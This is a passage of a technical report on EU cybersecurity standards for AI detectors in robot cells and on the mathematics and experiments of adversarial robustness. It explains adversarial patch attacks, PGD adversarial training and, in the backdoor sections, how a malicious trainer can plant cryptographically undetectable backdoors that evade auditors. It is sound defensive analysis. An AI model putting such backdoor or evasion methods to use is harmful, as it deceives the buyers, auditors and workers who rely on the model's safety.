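CEN and CENELEC are writing the standard meant to support Article 15(5). Their draft, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. Its catalogue entry gave January 2027 as the planned publication date and listed the draft as not yet harmonised, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

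Under the draft, a provider first determines the circumstances in which the system operates, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. The results of this process can feed into the overall risk management for the AI system, which also considers safety, and the draft does not create a separate risk management system. The same assessment could therefore cover both the vest and an ordinary detection failure.

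The measures for each kind of attack have the same five headings as Article 15. Applied to the vest, they might look like this:

- Prevent: train the detector on adversarial patterns.
- Detect: look for suspicious patterns while the cell is running.
- Respond: stop the arm when one appears.
- Resolve: retrain the detector and test it again.
- Control: limit the arm's speed, so that a missed detection does less harm.

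The draft standard prEN 18282 covers attacks that use a vest with bold shapes, but a manufacturer who reads only its definition of an adversarial example could miss this. That definition describes an input with "a small perturbation" compared to a typical one, which fits faint digital noise better than the vest. But the draft treats adversarial attacks and model evasion under one heading, and it defines evasion as altering the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change.

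The draft has separate measures against the poisoning of training data and of models, and a section on testing resistance to poisoning. Its definition of data poisoning also includes manipulated data that a system retrieves during operation. The draft goes further than section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation, which protects the finished machine.

The acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 will determine whether it sets a measurable level of robustness. Its scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and the section on adversarial testing includes assumptions about what the attacker knows. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and EASA's objectives have no such threat model. But the section on acceptance criteria shares a single page with several others, which leaves little room for numerical limits for products as different as medical scanners and robot cells. The introduction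 also allows providers to use alternative measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify those measures in the technical documentation. Manufacturers will therefore most likely choose their own limits and justify them.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a broader standard, EN 304 223, with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover the life of a system from design to disposal. Developers must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, record where public training data came from in case someone has poisoned it, and test systems for security before release. Operators must watch for changes in behaviour that could indicate poisoning. The standard sets no attack strength or pass mark, so two developers could both comply with detectors that differ widely in robustness. The Commission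 addressed its request for standards supporting the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, so their prEN 18282 matters more to a manufacturer seeking a presumption of conformity.

### The duties for one robot cell

The table assumes that one company builds the robot cell, including the detector, and sells it in the EU.

| Duty | Start | What it means for the detector | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
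| Machinery Regulation, section 1.1.9 | 20 January 2027 | Protect the model file and record changes to it | A notified body if the detector is self-evolving, otherwise the manufacturer |
| Machinery Regulation, section 1.2.1 | 20 January 2027 | Withstand foreseeable malicious attempts, arguably including the vest | As above |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 | Address poisoning and adversarial inputs where appropriate, if the detector is high-risk | As above |
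| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Secure the product, supply updates and handle vulnerabilities | Usually the manufacturer |

National market surveillance authorities can investigate the product after it goes on sale. EUROGIP explains that, in principle, there is no separate assessment under the AI Act. This saves work but removes a check on the assessors. The 2026 amendment introduces codes for the types of AI that a notified body designated under the AI Act is competent to assess, including one for systems that process images and video. A body that assesses the robot cell needs designation only under the Machinery Regulation, so its competence in machine learning depends on how strictly the national authority applies that regulation's criteria.

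Some evidence can serve both safety and security. A record of which model version is installed, with its signature, helps the manufacturer meet section 1.1.9, the Cyber Resilience Act and the change control that functional safety already requires. A laser scanner that stops the arm when the camera misses someone would provide redundancy against ordinary faults and also limit the harm from an adversarial vest. One series of trials, with workers in ordinary and adversarial vests, could test both uses. The manufacturer can keep the results in a single technical file, which the Cyber Resilience Act allows for products that fall under several EU laws.

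Other evidence, such as the failure rates behind the cell's SIL 2 rating, does not transfer. Those rates cover random hardware faults, and an engineer cannot add the detector's miss rate on adversarial vests to them without knowing how often someone will bring one in.

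## What mathematics proves about robustness, detection and backdoors

No freely available standard or law for cars, machines or aircraft sets a figure for how often a detector must be right under attack. Setting one requires knowing whether a detector can reach it and whether a test can confirm it. Mathematicians have proved results on both points, but mostly for an attacker who slightly changes every pixel of a digital image. A printed patch changes a small part of the image a great deal, so these results must be applied with care when supporting a safety requirement.

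### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial error. In the same notation as before, where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{for every}\ \delta\in\Delta\right]$$

Since $\Delta$ includes making no change at all, robust accuracy never exceeds nominal accuracy.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call the choice of $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes to an input, "a domain specific question". Most theorists choose a ball, which contains all changes of size at most ε. They scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and usually measure size with the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes add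 up.

A norm ball is a poor model of a patch attack. A patch can turn a black pixel white, which is a change of size 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and a ball of radius 1 around any image contains every other image, so no useful classifier could be robust within it. Engineers can instead define $\Delta$ for a patch directly, for instance as the set of all patterns inside one A4-sized rectangle on a person's chest. The definition of robust accuracy still applies to this $\Delta$, but most of the theorems don't.

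One result that does carry over is a simple piece of bookkeeping from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019):

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the nominal error, and boundary error is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change. SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians restricts only the natural error. If a requirement allowed 10% misses under attack, a detector that already missed 7% could have at most three percentage points of boundary error. The paper also introduces a training method, TRADES, whose loss has one term for ordinary mistakes and another that pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The equation alone doesn't show whether a developer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

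### A task where accuracy costs robustness

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which the two goals provably conflict. The right answer $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 0.95. Another $d$ weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, each weak feature is almost useless on its own. Averaging them leaves the mean at 0.03 or −0.03 but shrinks the variance to 1/10,000, so the sign of the average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely on the average and largely ignore the strong feature.

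Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. That is too little to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. But shifting every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the classifier that relies on that average is wrong more than 99% of the time.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the nominal error is at most $e$, then

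$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

For $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% nominal accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% nominal accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% nominal and robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs that look the same with and without an attack. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 while its weak features lean towards −1. Without an attack, it belongs to class −1 and has the wrong strong feature, which happens in 5% of that class. Under attack, it belongs to class +1 and has the right strong feature, which happens in 95% of that class. The classifier has to give both the same answer, and answering +1 is right for the attacked inputs but wrong for the ordinary ones. Each percentage point of ordinary error therefore raises robust accuracy by at most 95/5 = 19 points.

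More data or a bigger network can't remove this limit, because it comes from the task itself. A customer who demands 99% nominal and 90% robust accuracy may therefore be asking for something no supplier can deliver. But the theorem shows only that such tasks exist, and pedestrian detection may not be one of them.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also objects that the attacker in this example does not produce proper adversarial inputs. If a member of class +1 has a strong feature of −1 and the attacker shifts its weak features too, all the evidence points to −1, and a person who knew the distribution would give the same "wrong" answer as the classifier. The objection seems fair for a task where there is nothing to classify beyond the features themselves. It has less force on a road, because a pedestrian with a patch on the chest is still a pedestrian.

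### Whether real images leave room for both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are not like the toy task. They prove that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy against changes smaller than $r$. This classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An image of a dog is at distance zero from the dogs and at least $2r$ from the cats. After a change smaller than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from the dogs and more than $r$ from the cats.

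They then measured the gaps in four commonly used image datasets. The distances below are in the ℓ∞ norm, and the theorem applies if the gap is at least twice the attack size.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest gap between classes in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
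| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The gaps are large enough in all four once a few duplicates and very noisy images are excluded. The toy task has no gap, because normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which assumption fits real images.

For standard benchmarks, the evidence favours Yang and colleagues. But a supplier could not ship their classifier, because it needs every possible image of each class and a developer has only a sample. The networks they actually trained for robustness still lost accuracy.

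The gap may also be smaller on a road than in a benchmark. A person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge at dusk might differ from the hedge by only a few grey levels. Restricting a system to clear daylight, as SMIRK's developers did, would then make both robustness and ordinary detection easier to achieve. Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and that self-driving cars need much broader robustness than resistance to small pixel changes.

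A newer result doesn't need the gap. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the decision boundaries of the most accurate and the most robust classifiers, when both boundaries can take any shape. For an attack of size ε, the boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, so a small attack budget requires only a small shift. They say the result of Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, although it covers all classifiers. The new theorem doesn't contradict that result, because the theorem assumes continuous data, whereas the strong feature in the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues takes only two values.

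However, with a finite sample, the proof requires a number of examples that grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For ten input values, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 2$, that is about $10^{20}$ examples, and a small colour image has about 150,000 input values.

Nobody has shown that the conflict is unavoidable for camera images, so a manufacturer can't excuse a fragile detector by citing the toy task. The more hopeful theorems don't help a safety engineer either, because they prove that a robust classifier exists but don't show how to train one from a realistic amount of data.

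### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated ball can alter a model's answer on a particular image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one for networks of almost any size. Their method adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

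Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 norm below $R$ can alter the combined answer, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image. When an attacker changes the image, the cloud shifts by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. In the two-class case, the worst possible network switches its answer at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even for this network, the leading answer keeps more than half of the votes until the shift reaches $R$. The formula for $R$ is the best possible, because for any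 larger shift, some network with the same vote shares on the original image changes its leading answer.

If σ is 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.99 and $p_B$ is 0.01, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326, so $R$ is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads a change of size $R$ evenly over all of them, each value changes by about 0.003, or about three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by one full grey level would exceed the radius.

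The attacker could instead concentrate the change in a small patch. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, contains 7,500 colour values. Changing each by half the scale gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the certified radius. The network might still recognise a person wearing that patch, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

There are other obstacles to using such a certificate as safety evidence:

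- It applies to one image. Certifying a test set gives an average for that set, and the camera will record different images on the road.
- It is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. That took 110 seconds per image, while SMIRK processes ten images a second.
- It covers whether the answer changes, so a network can have a valid certificate for a wrong answer.
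- The practical version of the method can abstain when the vote is close, and an attacker can force it to do so with a change slightly smaller than $R$. For the robot cell an abstention could simply stop the arm. An emergency braking system would need a rule for what to do next.

Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware, so running the smoothed model in a vehicle is much more realistic than certifying each frame.

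Recent work addresses how much computation certification takes and how large a radius it covers. *RRISE* (2026) puts the standard method at more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images and seeks to certify new images with fewer runs of the network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level may differ between images as long as it stays constant within each certified region, which helps at both small and large radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that smoothing usually requires training the network on noisy images, which lowers its ordinary accuracy and prevents buyers from certifying an off-the-shelf model directly. Faster certificates would make the method more practical, but a certified radius of 2 or 3 is still far too small to cover a patch attack.

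### Detecting an attack instead of resisting it

A network that can't always give the right answer under attack might still be able to detect that something is wrong. Detection seems easier than answering correctly, and safety engineers already give credit for it through diagnostic coverage, the proportion of dangerous failures that a safety mechanism detects.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that robust detection is not much easier than robust classification. A runtime detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either rejects the altered image or still classifies it correctly. One can use any such detector to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is equally robust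 at distance ε/2.

The construction runs the detector on the incoming image and uses its answer if it gives one. If the detector rejects the image, the construction searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses the answer for that one. The search must succeed, because the unaltered original is within ε/2. Whatever image it finds is within ε/2 of the attacked image and therefore within ε of the original. At that distance the detector either rejects or is right, and it didn't reject, so the answer is right. The same reasoning shows that an error-correcting code able to detect ten errors can correct five.

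No computer could carry out the search for a real network, so the theorem doesn't produce a usable classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. One published detector was reported to have a robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, a distance at which the best classifiers known at the time reached 30%. Either the detector's developers had unknowingly made a major breakthrough in classification, or they had tested against weak attacks. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed.

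An assessor can do the same with a supplier's figure for diagnostic coverage by halving the distance and asking whether the claim would be believable for a plain classifier. The check can show only that a claim is implausible, and a good detector could still pass it. It also has no bearing on how well a detector recognises fog or an overturned truck, because those inputs don't come from a search for the worst case.

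The accuracy trade-off extends to detectors as well. On the toy task, a detector with 99% nominal accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy if the attacker may make changes twice as large as before. (Tramèr's text gives half the distance at this point, but the theorem implies double.)

This proof doesn't apply to patches. It relies on the triangle inequality, which means that two changes of size ε/2 can't add up to more than ε. The size of a patch is usually the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the inequality. A small patch on the left of an image and another on the right make two separate patches, which no single patch of twice the size can reproduce. It therefore remains open whether detecting a patch is much easier than classifying the image correctly despite it. Tramèr also cites certified defences designed for patches, so a proof of robustness against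 printed patterns is conceivable, provided the requirement states how large the pattern may be.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

The theorems so far assume that the developer is honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a malicious company that trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any input to get whatever output it wants. The paper's example is a bank's loan model, where changing the last digits of the requested amount guarantees approval.

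One of their constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can create but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check to the model that tests whether the fine detail of an input contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so testing it on more images won't help. Further training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. An auditor who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

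Another construction defeats that auditor too. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Even with all the weights and training data, the auditor could not tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one without solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, one based on random Fourier features and the other with a single hidden layer.

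Undetectable backdoors also limit what robustness tests can show. If a perfectly robust training method existed, a dishonest trainer might deliver a model that no efficient test could distinguish from the robust one, even though every input had an adversarial version. Passing a robustness test would then be evidence of robustness only if the trainer could be trusted. A smoothing certificate still guarantees that no change inside its ball alters the prediction, but the trainer can make the backdoor require a larger change.

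Two papers from 2026 extend the result to deeper networks:

- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), cover deep networks that begin with a fixed random layer, take whole-number inputs and have later layers that neither stretch nor squeeze distances too much. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish a tampered network from an honest one.
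- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), cover pretrained image classifiers, including ones for traffic signs, but they rely on a hardness assumption and compare the tampered model with a noise-altered version of the original that they count as clean.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe an unusual backdoor in deep networks, in which adding a secret pattern to an image changes the image noticeably but hardly changes the network's output. They suggest that an attacker could use this to cause false negatives. However, the pattern is fixed in advance, so the theorem doesn't show how to make the network mistake a worker for an empty floor. They also report that, with the 2022 construction for random Fourier features, an ordinary attacker without the key can do better than the key's owner, so an undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful.

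An attacker would also find it difficult to use a physical trigger. A signature requires exact digits, and a pattern printed on a vest would hardly survive lighting, distance and camera noise with its digits intact. The attacker might have to insert the altered image electronically, which ordinary cybersecurity can make difficult. The theorems therefore establish that acceptance tests cannot rule out a backdoor in general, but not that someone could trigger one by walking into the robot cell.

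A buyer could respond by controlling how the supplier trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways a supplier could prove that it ran the agreed training program with random numbers the buyer provided. These methods suit a supplier that only rents out computing power, but they do not yet work well for one that also designs the training method, which is what a manufacturer usually pays for.

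### What changes if the attacker only touches the data

An attacker who adds altered images to a training set has less power than the company that trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this attacker cannot hide a trigger rule the way cryptography hides a key, as long as the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

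This is because the model had to learn the rule from those examples. If ordinary training could learn it from a thousand labelled images, a defender with a thousand similar images can learn it the same way. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Hiding a secret key in the rule makes no difference, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

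In the earlier example, a detector misses anyone who wears a particular orange badge. After an accident, investigators who had the weights and enough pictures of people with and without the badge could reconstruct the rule, including variants of the badge that the attacker hadn't used yet. They would first have to find those pictures, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't help with that. It also doesn't cover tampering with the weights or the random numbers.

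The result gives manufacturers a reason to treat data suppliers and model suppliers differently. A plant that trains its own detector on purchased images could require a permanent archive of the images and labels, which investigators could search after an incident. If the plant buys a trained model instead, the same archive would not reveal an attack made through the random numbers, because the data would be clean.

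### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, building on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, we can choose a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it again to add the two results, which cancels $u$. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of error, so the procedure goes wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the majority answer almost always gives the right sum, even if we don't know which inputs are faulty.

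For a learned model, the defender similarly runs the model on random inputs that resemble ordinary data, where a backdoor rarely operates, and uses the results to calculate the answer for the suspicious input without running the model on it directly. Randomised smoothing doesn't give this protection, because its noisy copies all lie close to the suspicious input and a malicious trainer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

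The calculation works only if the true answers follow a known kind of pattern. For instance, if they lie close to a straight line, the values at a few other points determine the value at the point of interest. The 2024 proofs cover functions that are nearly linear or polynomial, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. Detecting a person in a camera image is not known to fit any of these categories. The paper guarantees that the cleaned model is accurate on average and behaves essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor, but not that its answer to each input is correct.

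Choudhary and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers should work on neutralising backdoors without first detecting them. No method for doing this is proven yet for camera-based detectors, so a safety case for the robot cell can't cite one as a safety mechanism.

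## Experiments on what robustness costs in accuracy

The theorems don't establish how much accuracy on unattacked images a camera-based detector must lose to resist attacks, so developers have to train detectors and measure the drop. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and corrects its answers on the attacked images.

### How adversarial training works

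Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a short attack called projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a version for small colour photographs with a budget of 8/255, so each colour value may change by at most 8 levels on the scale of 0 to 255. In outline, it works like this:

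1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. For every colour value, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move each value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, and trim any total change that exceeds 8/255.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, and start on the next batch.

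The ten attack steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. Bartoldson and colleagues also use the TRADES loss, whose β setting determines how much weight the attacked images get.

### How researchers measure robustness

A weak attack makes almost any model look robust. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, therefore fixes the budget and tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Defences could still resist AutoAttack better than other attacks, so *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of a particular defence.

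One 2020 model on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% under a more persistent attack. A published robust accuracy is an upper limit for the model and test set used, because later attacks can lower it but not raise it.

The table gives the best results for three standard datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The undefended figures and the ImageNet row come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores than the leaders on both CIFAR datasets.

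| Dataset and budget | Best undefended model, nominal accuracy | Robust model | Nominal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | RobustBench leader | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1% | RobustBench leader | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1% | Wu and colleagues | 82.5% | 44.1% |
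| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | Most robust model in Bunzel's comparison | 78.8% | 62.1% |

An undefended network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard correctly classifies 94.8% of ordinary images and none of the attacked ones. In 2018, the best-known adversarially trained model scored 87.1% on ordinary images and 44.0% on attacked ones. Both figures have improved a good deal since then.

The ImageNet score under attack may be a little too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone and the model uses an add-on called MeanSparse. When researchers adapted the attack to MeanSparse on CIFAR-10, the accuracy under attack of a model with that add-on fell from 75.3% to 73.1%.

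Comparing a robust model with the best undefended one also overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the two often have different architectures. On ImageNet, Bunzel could compare all 30 robust models with undefended models of the same architecture. The robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average, with results ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

### What more data and larger models have changed

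Some of the apparent trade-off came from a shortage of training images. When Wu and colleagues trained a model only on the original CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 77.2% on ordinary images and 56.9% under a simpler attack than AutoAttack. When images from a generative model made up nine tenths of the training mix, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%.

Using a larger model and training it longer helped less. Increasing the model from 85 million to 302 million weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.2%, and training the larger model five times as long raised it to 75.0%. Nominal accuracy improved with both changes.

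Putting more weight on robustness doesn't always make a model more robust. When Wu and colleagues raised this weight, β, from 3 to 6, nominal accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.1%, and accuracy under attack also fell slightly. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model is more robust because its supplier accepted lower accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this progress can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted equations that predict the loss from these quantities. The equations predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

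They also showed attacked images to people. In about 10% of cases, the original label no longer fitted the altered image, so people's answers didn't match it either. This seems to explain the predicted ceiling. A requirement of, say, 95% robust accuracy at this budget would therefore partly test whether the detector agrees with labels that no longer fit. The same could happen with a distant pedestrian, who may cover no more pixels than a CIFAR image has.

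### Object detectors

Detectors have a harder job than classifiers because they must also find each object. Researchers usually score them by average precision, which falls both when the detector misses objects and when it reports objects that aren't there. In the version called AP50, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. Because AP50 reflects both kinds of error, an engineer can't convert it directly into a share of missed pedestrians.

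Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained several detectors on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. A detector's backbone is the part that extracts features from the image, and developers normally train it on a large classification dataset first. Earlier work had added attacks only in the later detection training, but Li and colleagues started from backbones already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table shows AP50 for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with an attack budget of 4/255.

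| Training | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training of the detector only | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial training of backbone and detector | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| The same, with a newer backbone | 55.4 | 32.4 |
| The same, with more computation in the backbone | 56.5 | 33.3 |

Better methods again improved scores both on ordinary images and under attack. But even the best version scores nearly six points lower on ordinary images than an undefended detector with an older backbone, and its score under attack is little more than half of the undefended detector's score on ordinary images.

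The detectors did worst on small objects. On a stricter average, the undefended detector scored 24.3 for small objects, while the adversarially trained one with the older backbone scored 15.0 without an attack and 5.6 under attack. This is a problem for emergency braking, because a pedestrian who is still far enough away for the car to stop covers few pixels. The attacks mainly made the detectors miss objects and mistake background for objects. These errors correspond to SMIRK's two hazards, a missed pedestrian and ghost braking.

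Li and colleagues also retested RobustDet, a detector that appeared to avoid the trade-off. It scored 75.4 on ordinary images from another dataset, and its developers had reported 41.5 under attack. Li and colleagues used the developers' code and trained model and kept the same attack budget, but when they made the attack take smaller steps, the score under attack fell to 0.7. Three years later, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes RobustDet as better than two adversarial training methods on both ordinary and attacked images. An engineer who read only the newer paper could pick a detector with almost no robustness.

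All of these attacks change every pixel slightly. *PBCAT* (2025) describes adversarial training against patches and other physical attacks, and tests it on person detection. Patches computed on other detectors had almost no effect on the resulting models. Defences that filter the image or suppress unusual features, without adversarial training, all failed against adaptive attacks that use printed textures. Ordinary adversarial training with small changes to every pixel also gave some protection against physical attacks, although its training examples contain nothing like a patch.

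### Segmentation and 3D detection

Some driving systems use segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or traffic sign. *SegPAR* (2026) tests an attack that changes only a few pixels and uses the model's outputs but not its weights. Adversarial training helped substantially on Cityscapes, a dataset of high-resolution street scenes, but only marginally on a lower-resolution dataset of everyday photographs. Resolution may be part of the reason, since a larger image gives an attacker more pixels to search. If so, a car maker that shrinks images to save computing time could lose some of the protection.

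SegPAR also targets individual classes. Its attack sharply reduced the scores for persons, riders, traffic lights and traffic signs within about 200 queries to the model, far fewer than an older attack needed. An average over all classes could hide this, because most of the pixels in a street scene show road, buildings and sky.

Adversarial training has helped 3D detectors less. These models estimate where objects are around the car. *SABER* (2025) tested it on BEVDet, a 3D detector that uses several cameras. The researchers optimised the shape and surface of an object to disrupt detection when inserted into a scene, then fine-tuned BEVDet for two passes through data containing adversarial objects. Its scores still dropped substantially when they inserted an object optimised against the original model. An object optimised against the fine-tuned model would probably do more damage. However,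 two passes is little training, so longer training might still work.

### Fog, noise and blur

Robustness to attacks would be easier to justify if it also improved accuracy in bad weather. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for images with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Its top model classifies 96.6% of ordinary images and 92.8% of corrupted ones correctly, a far smaller drop than any model shows under attack. The leading models on this leaderboard are different from those that lead under attack, and they use methods such as pruning networks, combining several networks, and training on mixed and noisy images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the attack leaderboard scores 93.7% on clean images, so it would have to lose less than one percentage point on corrupted images to match the 92.8%.

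Architecture may matter as much as robust training. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks*, Yamada and Otani (2022) studied whether a classifier's robustness to changed conditions carries over when developers build a detector or segmentation model on it. A Swin Transformer without robust training kept more of its robustness than convolutional networks did.

A manufacturer therefore needs separate tests for attacks and for weather. These experiments offer little evidence that adversarial training also protects against fog, and a good result in fog is no evidence of robustness to adversarial patches.

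### Choosing between two detectors

The following figures are illustrative. Detector A misses 2% of pedestrians normally and 60% of those whom an attacker has given an adversarial patch. Detector B, after adversarial training, misses 4% and 20%. Let $q$ be the share of encounters with pedestrians that involve an attack. The overall miss rates are

$$m_A=0.02(1-q)+0.60q=0.02+0.58q$$

$$m_B=0.04(1-q)+0.20q=0.04+0.16q$$

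B misses fewer people only if $0.42q>0.02$, so $q$ has to exceed about 4.8%, or one encounter in 21. With no attacks, a fleet that meets a million pedestrians would miss 20,000 with A and 40,000 with B.

The threshold equals $c/(c+g)$, where $c$ is the extra miss rate on ordinary pedestrians and $g$ is the reduction in miss rate under attack. The CIFAR-10 figures give thresholds of the same order. The leading robust model is 1.1 points less accurate than the leaderboard's undefended network on ordinary images and 73.7 points more accurate on attacked ones, so the threshold is 1.5%. It rises to 7.3% if the comparison is with the best undefended model, assuming that model fails on every attacked image.

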